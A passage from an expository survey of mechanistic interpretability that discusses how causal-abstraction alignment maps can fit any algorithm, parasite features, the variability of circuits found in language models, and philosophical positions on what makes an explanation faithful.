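Even so, the coset account was incomplete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, and the results supported the same conclusion. They borrowed a stricter test from Gross and colleagues, which turns an explanation into a proof that the network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. The explanation supplies an idealised network that is easy to check. If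 the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its other scores by more than its scores can differ from the real network's, the real network must be right too.

They trained 100 networks on the task. Proofs based on the coset account never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. Proofs based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. They note that a guarantee of 0% does not refute an explanation, since turning an explanation into a proof involves pessimistic assumptions. But it does mean that the explanation leaves out too much to show why the network works.

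Their account combines the earlier two. Chughtai and colleagues had observed that each neuron is built from the entries of a matrix, and Stander and colleagues had observed that each neuron is constant on cosets, but neither group had worked out how the neurons fit together. In the new account, the matrices shuffle a small set of points among themselves, and the network has neurons for every pair of those points. The earlier accounts were therefore both incomplete, and a better one replaced them.

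For about half of the networks, the new account gave no guarantee either. Wu and colleagues inspected these networks and found that many departed from it, for example by lacking neurons for some of the pairs. A method that works for one network may thus be wrong for another with the same design and task.

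## When the mapping is unrestricted, every algorithm fits

Méloux and colleagues found many valid explanations even though their mappings could only assign an algorithm's variables to whole neurons. An alignment map can be much less restricted. If it can be any function, practically every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. Philosophers met a similar problem decades earlier when they asked what makes a physical object a computer.

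### Rocks, walls and programs

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every simple program, and in 1992 John Searle made a similar argument about a wall. Both were attacking the idea that an object implements a program whenever some mapping matches the object's successive states to the program's.

Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, while a rock warms in the sun from 20.1 degrees to 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4. If we map 20.1 and 20.3 to A, and 20.2 and 20.4 to B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B. We could map the same four temperatures to any other sequence of states.

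David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. If this one had started in B, it would have moved to A. The mapping for the rock covers only the temperatures that occurred, so it doesn't specify what would have happened otherwise. Chalmers also required the object to have separate parts that correspond to parts of the program's state and affect one another as the program's rules specify. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, philosophers generally presumed that stricter conditions like these would defeat the argument. Causal abstraction is a precise version of these conditions, since it requires the object and the program to respond alike to matching interventions.

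### Why every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that even the causal conditions are not enough. For any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions, some alignment map makes the two agree on every interchange intervention. The conditions are:

- The network already gives the right output for every input.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
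- Every output stays reachable, meaning that for each layer and each possible output, some setting of the layer's neurons produces that output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.

Because the theorem requires the network to produce the right outputs, "any algorithm" means any algorithm for the same task. The theorem does not imply, for example, that a network that adds numbers implements a spell-checking algorithm.

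The proof can be illustrated with the same-relation task and the circuit whose variable B₁ records whether the first pair matches. If all the inputs are numbered, the map can give the hidden state for input 7 the new coordinates (7, 7) and the one for input 12 the coordinates (12, 12), because each input has its own hidden state. The first coordinate can then stand for B₁, because it identifies the input and so determines whether the first pair matches.

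When a researcher runs the network on input 7 and replaces the first coordinate with its value from input 12, the result is (12, 7). No ordinary run produces this pair, so the map can send it to any hidden state not already in use. If the algorithm would output "no" after the matching intervention, the map sends (12, 7) to a hidden state from which the network outputs "no". At least one such state exists because every output stays reachable. A small enough change to that state leaves the output the same, so there are infinitely many others close to it. Doing this for every combination gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

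The network contributes very little to this result. It represents different inputs differently and can produce each output, while the map contains a table of what the algorithm would output. Sutter and colleagues call their construction a form of extreme overfitting.

Geiger, Harding and Icard consider this a stronger version of the old triviality argument, which plausibly also applies to the earlier causal definitions of implementation. Putnam's kind of mapping accounts for a single history. The new mapping gives each variable its own coordinate and gets the right answer after every swap, including swaps of several variables at once, so it meets the conditions Chalmers set for a rock to count as implementing a computation.

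The theorem assumes that neuron values are real numbers with unlimited precision, which no computer has. Its requirement that different inputs produce distinct hidden states can also fail. In the small hand-built network for the same-relation task, the first pair leaves h₁ and h₂ at 0 whether its objects are (0, 0) or (1, 1). That layer therefore doesn't contain the first object's identity, so an algorithm that remembers the first object until its last step cannot fit the layer under any map. Such failures are less likely in language models. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights keeps all its inputs distinct with probability 1, and they cite evidence that trained models come close to doing so.

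A definition of faithfulness based on causal abstraction, like the one by Barez and colleagues, also has to limit how the network can be mapped to an explanation. Otherwise, almost any explanation that gets the outputs right counts as faithful.

### Untrained networks that pass

Proving that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing flexibility. The simplest used single neurons, the next used rotations, and the most flexible were reversible neural networks, which can transform a hidden state in complicated ways and still recover it exactly.

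The first experiments used three-layer networks trained on the same-relation task. As in the original experiments by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, rotations located the two comparisons in the early layers but not in the third. With a reversible network as the map, the IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. The earlier result, which seemed to show where the network stores each comparison, therefore held only for rotations.

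The flexible maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. With every map, the IIA stayed near 50% for one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object. The hidden states seemed to contain that identity, and the researchers suspect that their map was too small. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that reversible networks could not learn the maps the theorem guarantees, but in the main experiments this was true only for that algorithm.

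Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to name the person who receives a drink in a sentence about two people, such as "Mary" when John hands it over. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. The most flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the maps still fitted them after training, though less well.

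These cases go beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that give the right outputs. Here the map supplied both the algorithm and the ability to do the task, so a perfect IIA with a flexible enough map is not even evidence that a model can do the task.

Training did change how flexible the map had to be. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout, but maps with one or two layers reached that level only as training went on. A linear map came close only at the end, and its score rose roughly along with the model's accuracy. We would expect this pattern if training gradually put the relevant variable into a form that can be recovered with a simple map.

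### Parasite features

Linear maps can't carry out the construction in the proof because they can't store a table of answers. They can still produce false matches, as with the gender neuron that appeared to control the choice between "is" and "are". Sutter and colleagues explain in *Parasite Features* that a model's hidden states often contain one direction that detects some property of the input and another that steers the output. A linear map can produce a false match by connecting the two directions, even if the model never connects them.

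When a researcher swaps one coordinate under a linear map, the new hidden state is

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] × w

Here r is the direction the map reads from and w is the direction it writes to. The bracket measures how much the two runs differ along r.

Suppose a model stores gender faintly, as −0.1 for "man" and 0.1 for "woman". Another value, n, controls the verb. It is −0.5 for both words, and the model produces "are" when n is positive. If r reads gender, the bracket is 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2. If w adds 5 to n for each unit, n rises by 1 to 0.5, and the model produces "are" after "man".

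A rotation could not do this because it has to read and write along the same direction, so it cannot amplify the signal. Even at the best angle, 45 degrees, it would raise n by only 0.1. But Sutter and colleagues proved that rotations can also create parasite features when the detecting signal is large enough compared with the values along the steering direction.

Their experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the hidden state and then stretches or squeezes two of the new coordinates. In Pythia-1B, such maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number, with strong effects in many layers. The effect also appeared in other models, including Qwen2-1.5B, where the best intervention made the targeted verb form about 17 times more probable relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, plain rotations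 did just as well as the more flexible maps.

This example would mislead nobody, since the models do not write "the woman are" without intervention. The carried 1 in two-digit addition is a more serious case because models could plausibly compute it, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had included it.

Deleting the matched region had barely affected addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Sutter and colleagues also tested whether they could match the model to incorrect arithmetic. A carry should change the answer by 10, but they trained maps in which a carry changed it by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. Every one of these maps worked at least 96.6% of the time, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the model computes a carry in that region.

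The researchers also plotted what the model outputs at each point of the two stretched coordinates. For real agreement between subject and verb, singular subjects lay in the region where the model outputs singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region where it outputs plural ones. For the carry, all the ordinary inputs lay in a band. Sums with a carry lay at different points along the band from sums without one, but the answer changed only across the band. The paper acknowledges that the model might still represent the carry in some non-linear form, but the researchers did not find one with this map.

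The definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model's normal operation, which Sutter and colleagues concede is hard to define for a neural network. They suggest that it is enough for the two properties to be unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are. A carry and a tens digit are related, so evidence that their directions are independent has to come from the network itself. Someone who calls a match parasitic is already making a claim about how the network really works.

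### The interpretability illusion

An earlier dispute concerned the same point. Sutter and colleagues recount that in 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" that also combines two directions. The first distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it does not vary between ordinary inputs. Patching along a direction halfway between them transfers the difference from the first to the second and changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues considered this intervention unfaithful because it relies on a part of the hidden state that has no effect on the rest of the network.

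Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a real representation can lie partly in a region that later layers do not use. For example, one layer might store the same property in two neurons, and the next layer might use only one of them. Transferring both values would be a reasonable way to transfer the property, even though one of the values has no effect. On this view, an intervention is not illusory merely because it involves an unused region.

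The reply is sound within its scope, but it does not justify the map that links gender to verb number. In that case, the steering direction is active in normal use, and the detecting direction may well have a real function elsewhere, such as helping to choose between "he" and "she". The error is in how the map connects them. Sutter and colleagues treat the illusion as a special case of parasite features.

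### Which maps to allow

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. This is reasonable because the next layer starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, so it can easily read anything stored along a direction. The restriction still allows for the helix that GPT-J uses to represent numbers, because the helix, though curved, lies within a subspace that a rotation can isolate.

But some networks store variables in other ways. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which the direction of a vector gives the symbol and its size gives the position. No rotation can separate two positions that lie on the same line. They knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model, but researchers who search only with linear maps are unlikely to find one.

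Simplicity is a more flexible criterion. A researcher could prefer the simplest map that gives a good match, or report how the IIA rises as the map becomes more complex. The results from the Pythia models support this approach, but Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity. Researchers who trained probes to read information out of networks faced the same trade-off and never settled it. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had partly learned the task itself. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful control. If the scores are similar, the match is weak evidence about what the network learned.

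Another proposal is to require the algorithm's variables to correspond to natural parts of the system. Requiring each variable to match a single neuron is too strict, because trained networks spread variables across many neurons. Matching variables to layers rules out too little, since the map in the theorem already works one layer at a time, in order. Some philosophers appeal to a deeper notion of naturalness, or to a separate theory of what internal states represent. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that either would need some basis other than the ability to predict and control the effects of interventions, because an unrestricted map already provides that perfectly.

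Success on new inputs is the most useful of these tests, but the result depends on how the new inputs differ from the training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, the IIA was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names. But parasite features can also pass this kind of test. In one experiment in *Parasite Features*, a map made the topic of a review, food or entertainment, control whether Llama-3.1-8B judged it positive or negative. The test used topic words and adjectives that were absent from the map's training data, and the intervention still raised the probability of the targeted judgement relative to the other by a factor of 37.

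A better test is whether the algorithm predicts what the model does on new inputs without any intervention. An algorithm in which food makes a review negative fails this test because the model relies on the adjectives. But the carrying algorithm passes, since it predicts correct sums and the model produces them. The evidence against that match came from deleting the region and from the absurd carries of 1 to 9. No single restriction rules out every false match, so a claim that a network implements an algorithm needs several of these checks.

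### Implementation that explains little

Geiger, Harding and Icard draw a different conclusion from the theorem. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map fits, however contrived the map, but argue that not every such fact is explanatory. They reason that explaining something causally means knowing what would change it. With the unrestricted map, a researcher can answer every such question that arises from the algorithm, and can change one variable while leaving the others alone. They even suggest reading the proof as a recipe for controlling a network in terms of any chosen algorithm.

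This position is consistent, but the control it offers comes largely from the map. Building the map in the proof requires already knowing what the algorithm would answer after every swap. The same method would work equally well for two algorithms that differ at every intermediate step, so it cannot show which steps led the network to its answer.

For a single, fully specified behaviour of one network at one moment, Geiger, Harding and Icard doubt that anyone could ask for more than a mapping that fits. But they add that researchers are almost never in that situation, because researchers see only a small sample of what a model does, want to know how it will change with further training, and usually study open-ended tasks. For example, a model that can tell whether a price in Canadian dollars falls between two limits should be able to do the same with Turkish lira. An explanation predicts this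 only if the network stores the new price in the same internal variable as the old one. There is reason to expect that if the mapping follows how the network stores prices, but not if the mapping is contrived.

Whether a map is good therefore depends on how the system works and learns, and on what someone wants to predict. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the appropriate restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. Two researchers who allow different maps could then agree on the result of every experiment but disagree about whether an algorithm explains a network's answer.

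## Different circuits for the same behaviour in language models

Researchers often find different circuits for the same behaviour in the same language model. This may be because the model has redundant parts, so that several subsets of it can produce the behaviour. The researchers may also have ablated the rest of the model in different ways, and so asked different questions about it. Or the search may be noisy, so that repeating it with the same method would give a different circuit. Only redundancy would suggest that the model has no single process for an explanation to match.

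### Searching for a second circuit

Researchers can list every circuit in a toy network, but in a language model they have to search, and a search usually returns only one circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed the search to look for circuits unlike those it had already found. They mostly studied how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" over "John" in sentences like the one about the drink.

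Their circuits consist of edges. An edge carries one component's output to a later component, and GPT-2 small has about 32,500 of them. The search gives every edge a switch and adjusts all the switches to minimise

loss = task error + a × edges kept + b × success without the circuit + c × edges reused

where a, b and c set the importance of each goal. The last term is the new one, and it penalises edges that belong to earlier circuits.

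The search found one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across the two. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Each circuit, with all edges outside it set to zero, gave the right name the higher score every time. Eight other tasks involving grammar and code gave similar results, with overlaps of 5% to 11%. Across 20 searches on the name task, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

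Chen and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that all these circuits are active when the model runs normally, unlike backups that respond to damage. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, 93% of the second circuit's edges remained, but the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. If the second circuit were an independent route to the answer, the model should have kept working. Either the edges it shares with the first circuit are essential, or it works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

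*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. After the researchers removed the circuit they had found, a new search of the remaining edges recovered almost nothing in any of four models. That search could have missed a replacement circuit spread over many more edges.

The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found shows that a circuit run alone can work differently from the full model. Its three edges lead from the input to the first MLP, from there to an attention head in a late layer, and from that head to the output. It chose the right name 86.7% of the time. The head is one of the two negative name movers, which normally lower the score of the right name, "Mary". The circuit supplies the content that the head copies but leaves out the inputs that direct its attention, so the head presumably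 attends to all earlier words equally. It would then lower the score of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary", which appears once, and so favour the answer it normally works against.

When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges, their search no longer found a circuit that was right more than 80% of the time. It succeeded again once they split the sentences by whether the right name came first or second. They take this as evidence that no edge is essential, but the split also makes the task easier, because a circuit could now succeed in one group by always picking the first name.

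### More circuits than scores

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the score of the right answer, a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. There are far more circuits than distinguishable sums, so many circuits must have effects too similar to tell apart.

For example, there are 847,660,528 possible circuits made of 10 edges chosen from 40. If each edge contributes between −1 and 1, a circuit's total lies between −10 and 10 and can take only 2,001 values when rounded to the nearest 0.01. At least one of these values must belong to more than 400,000 circuits. With enough circuits sharing a value, some will have few edges in common. If the right answer normally scores well above the alternatives, differences as small as 0.01 won't change the answer.

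This argument is weaker than it looks, because the sums have to match on every prompt at once. Three prompts already give about 8 billion combinations of rounded values, more than the number of circuits, so two circuits need not share one. A real model has many more edges, and therefore more possible circuits, but researchers also test it on many more prompts, which increases the number of combinations. The proof also treats the network as linear near its normal state and leaves out the rescaling steps. Most importantly, counting shows only that two circuits agree with each other, while the proof assumes that they also agree with the full model.

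### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied groups of neurons small enough to test every subset. The model had to answer two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", the model first has to identify the main character, Simba.

For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in the values they had when the model was given only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In this example, the answer counted as flipped if "Simba" then scored higher than "Scar". Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the selected neurons to see whether two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer.

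| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Of these, flipped by non-overlapping subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

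Simple addition would produce the same pattern. Suppose patching any of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons will flip the answer, and the 12 can be split into three separate sets of four. If the lead is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven out of 12 must overlap. The measured effects were roughly additive, although the neurons differed in strength and their combined effect was somewhat smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

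The non-overlapping subsets may therefore be parts of one combined effect, rather than separate mechanisms, with any large enough share being sufficient to change the answer. The experiment also doesn't show that all the patched neurons represent Simba. Patching in values from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead, so part of the effect was general disruption.

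### How the choice of ablation changes the result

In another experiment, Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B choose a country's capital from two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect. Zeroing the group had just as large an effect on reworded questions, and it lowered the lead by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, the neurons looked like part of how the model recalls capitals.

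But replacing these neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The values hardly vary between questions, so they carry little information about which capital to choose. Both results are correct, because the two experiments test different things. Setting the neurons to zero tests whether the model needs their output at all, while patching in values from another question tests whether it needs whatever differs between the two questions. The neurons matter to the answer in the first sense but, as far as the experiment could tell, not in the second.

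Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, note that different heads can also appear necessary for choosing "Mary" depending on whether the researcher patches from a sentence with the names swapped or from one with a different template. In their own experiments on models trained to write steps of mathematical proofs, even the rule for breaking ties had a large effect. Two models seemed to share many heads when a fixed rule decided between heads with equal scores, but far fewer when the choice was random.

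Researchers also have to decide how much of the model's behaviour a circuit should reproduce, and some of the apparent redundancy comes from requiring very little. Chen and colleagues compared two requirements using a second search method, Edge Pruning. When circuits only had to rank the right name above the wrong one, the least similar pair shared 6.4% of their edges. When circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair shared 34%.

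### 15,840 ways to find a circuit

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much these choices matter in combination. The EU's AI Act motivated the study because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document how their systems work. Circuits are an obvious source of evidence for this, but only if two competent analysts would report much the same circuit.

Mahale again used GPT-2 small and the name task. The study varied seven choices, including the search objective, the type of ablation, the measure of success and the sample of prompts, using only options from published software. This gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mainly used and how widely it was spread.

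The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) to a few components, mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

Much of this disagreement comes from the sizes of the circuits, which ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. About a third had 10 edges and over a quarter had 10,000, and two circuits of those sizes can share at most 0.1% of their combined edges. Among circuits of equal size, 27.5% of pairs gave different statements, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. Mahale concludes that the circuits carry real information, but not enough for an audit. The 27.5% figure understates the disagreement among smaller circuits, because circuits of 5,000 or more edges touched so many components that they all gave the same statement. At each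 smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs differed.

Mahale argues that the circuits are more than different descriptions of one mechanism, because they succeed on different prompts. Their agreement scored 0.015, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, so many of them barely performed the task. The largest were right about 95% of the time, but even circuits that use the same method can make scattered errors on different prompts. The low score is better evidence that many of these circuits are poor than that GPT-2 small chooses the name in many ways.

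No single choice explained most of the disagreement. Using the same measure of success throughout lowered it from 73.2% to 59.4%, the largest reduction from any one choice. Using the same sample of prompts lowered it only to 73.1%. This small drop doesn't rule out an effect of sampling, because the other choices still varied and could cause nearly as much disagreement by themselves.

### Repeating the same search

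Measuring the noise in a circuit search requires repeating the search with the same method. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that even a component's exact effect varies widely between inputs, and that the approximations researchers use to save time add further error. As a result, slight changes to the data or settings can produce very different circuits. Chen and colleagues found an especially clear case with ACDC, a widely used method that removes edges one at a time. They changed only the order in which ACDC examined heads within each layer, an order that corresponds to nothing in the model. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one run's circuit, only 174 appeared in every run's circuit.

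*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether such differences affect what a circuit does. The researchers had five Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a sequence, using either common or rare words, and extracted 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequencies shared 36.6% of their edges. Repeated searches on words of the same frequency produced circuits that shared only 38.5%, so the low overlap between frequencies is weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

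The researchers then tested the edges that seemed specific to one word frequency on words of the other frequencies. The edges helped 81% to 97% as much there as on the words the search had selected them for. In every model but the smallest, edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests were capable of detecting a difference, since they found one in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules. So for this copying task, the different circuits are better explained as noisy samples of one mechanism than as rival processes.

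A better search method can't remove all of the variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, developed a method that finds much more consistent circuits across samples of similar prompts. But the circuits still changed when they reworded the prompts, which they attribute to the model itself using different circuits for different templates.

### Stable parts that do everything

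Some circuits are quite stable across prompts for the same task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. They studied five models with two to four billion weights. At the level of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, each circuit contained the top 10% of components. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared for at least half of the prompts. For the median model and task, the task's circuit covered 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit.

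However, the stable circuits were not very task-specific. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. These blocks probably do general work that the model needs for almost any prompt. Addition was a partial exception, since ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

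Individual neurons, by contrast, were more specific to each task but varied between prompts. Ablating a task's neurons did 29.4 points more damage than ablating another task's, but the neurons that recurred across prompts made up only 3.9% of a typical prompt's circuit. An explanation in terms of large components would therefore be stable but nearly the same for addition and science questions, while one in terms of neurons would distinguish the tasks but would have to change with almost every prompt.

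The stability also depends on using one method throughout. When Li and Subramani scored the components with a second method, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, where 1 means identical. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

### One circuit for several mechanisms

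Circuits may also vary between prompts because the model handles those prompts differently. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that a standard circuit search can hide this difference. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. A circuit found on addition alone scored 0.92 for circuit faithfulness on addition but −0.17 on boxes, which is worse than ablating every component. A single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Nearly all its edges came from the separate circuits for the two tasks. High circuit faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

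A model can also use different circuits for variants of what people consider a single task. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for naming the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that question but only 0.27 for naming the eighth. Rai and colleagues compared the circuits for 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked for the other variant. In 86, only one of the two did, and in 7, neither did.

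They therefore proposed first grouping the prompts on which similar edges seem to matter, then searching for a circuit in each group. On a mixture of name sentences and repeated sequences, this separated the two tasks perfectly in GPT-2 small, and each group's circuit worked well only on its own task. The method was less reliable within a single task. Among the seven pairs in which neither variant's circuit had worked for the other variant, four showed a clear split between the new circuits, compared with two when the researchers grouped prompts at random. For the remaining pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

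A model could use different circuits for different prompts and still have a single true reasoning process behind each answer. For example, it could have one definite way of finding the first object and another way of finding the eighth. Testing an explanation of one answer against a circuit averaged over the whole task would then be a mistake, because the circuit might include steps that the model never used for that answer.

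## Defining faithfulness relative to a level of description

A model may find the first object in a list one way and the eighth another way, and each answer can still have one true explanation. Conclusions are harder to draw when several accounts of one network pass the same tests on the same answers. Realists think researchers haven't found the right account yet. Pluralists think several accounts can be right for different purposes, and pragmatists think an account only has to let researchers predict and control what the network does. Each position leads to a different definition of a faithful explanation.

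### One explanation to be found

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend realism. They hold that a network which does well on new data contains an "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it learned in training. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. To test the match, they compare the explanation with the network layer by layer. If the explanation predicts activations sᵢ for layer i and the network actually has activations xᵢ there, then a faithful explanation requires

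sᵢ ≈ xᵢ

for every layer, across the chosen range of inputs. Getting the final outputs right is not enough, because a different algorithm could do that too.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for the ur-explanation by adapting the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. They reason similarly that a network could hardly predict new data so well unless its internal structures corresponded to something real in the data, and that a researcher's explanation could hardly predict the activations in every layer unless it roughly matched the ur-explanation.

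They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, which doesn't follow. Putnam infers approximate truth from success, so his argument supports both of two conflicting explanations if they succeed equally well. In one of the small XOR networks, two formulas fitted perfectly but conflicted over whether the network makes a redundant check. A layer-by-layer comparison might rule one of them out, but someone would have to show that.

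The comparison can also be too strict. Everything in the circuit for the same-relation task is correct, but the circuit has no counterpart for the network's second hidden layer, so it predicts no activations there. A sentence such as "I carried the one" predicts no activations in any layer, so anyone testing it must first decide what it implies about the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists, but they accept that the best explanation depends on what people want to do with it. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a coarser explanation than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour. They add that even the measure of precision is a choice. So they differ from pluralists mainly in believing that all the descriptions share a single target.

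### Several explanations for different purposes

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that there is a "One True Decomposition", a single correct way to divide a network into parts. One of their examples is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that learns to re-express a network's vectors as a few active features. Depending on the researcher's settings, it may find one broad feature, such as "a number near 36", or several narrow ones, such as 35, 36 and 37. Williams and colleagues suggest that both sets of features may describe the network, at different levels of detail, whereas researchers who expect one correct set treat the variation as a defect.

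They compare this with biology. An account of a brain circuit treats a neuron's firing as a single event, while an account of the cell explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither account is more real, and researchers choose between them according to their goals. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly treats work on neurons, features and circuits as describing computation at different scales. The philosopher Angela Potochnik, whom *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* cites as a pluralist, argues more generally that the world is too complex for one comprehensive explanation.

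The best-known set of levels comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 described three ways to study any system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the inputs and outputs and what steps lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical machinery that carries out those steps. For 36 + 59, the computational level would be addition, the algorithmic level would be the routes for the last digit and the size of the sum, and the implementation level would be the matrix multiplications on a chip. The Clock and the Pizza are the same at the computational level because they compute the same function, but they differ at the algorithmic level.

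Marr's levels are a useful start, but they are too coarse for judging explanations. One description of bubble sort might include every swap, while another gives only the list after each pass. Both belong to the algorithmic level, but an explanation could be right about the passes and wrong about the swaps.

Daniel Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" offers a reason to count coarse descriptions as true even when they contain errors. He argued that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a full list of the data. GPT-J, for instance, got about four-fifths of its 10,000 test sums right. "It adds the two numbers", followed by a list of its errors, is still much shorter than a list of all 10,000 answers. Dennett also thought that two people could find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own rate of error, with no deeper fact making one of them right.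 Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise equate structure with compressibility, but data that can be compressed in one way may also be compressible in another.

Pluralism works well for descriptions that differ in detail or purpose. It helps less with the two XOR formulas, which had the same purpose and level of detail but gave conflicting accounts of what the network does.

### Explanations that only have to work

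A pragmatist can accept both formulas. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes this option, citing the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that a scientific theory can be acceptable without being true if it fits what people can observe. On this view, an explanation that lets people predict and control a network doesn't have to be unique. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that a pragmatist considers two theories equivalent if they yield the same predictions and interventions.

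The paper on XOR networks compares rival explanations with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which involve different basic quantities but predict the same motion. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at distance x from its resting point. The Lagrangian uses the weight's velocity, v, and the Hamiltonian its momentum, p:

L = ½mv² − ½kx²

H = p²/2m + ½kx²

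In the Lagrangian version, the weight follows a path such that changing the path slightly leaves the total of L over time the same, to a first approximation. This gives m × acceleration = −kx. In the Hamiltonian version, the state changes from moment to moment according to two rules: x changes at the rate p/m, and p changes at the rate −kx. Combining the rules gives the same equation, so no measurement of the weight could favour one version over the other.

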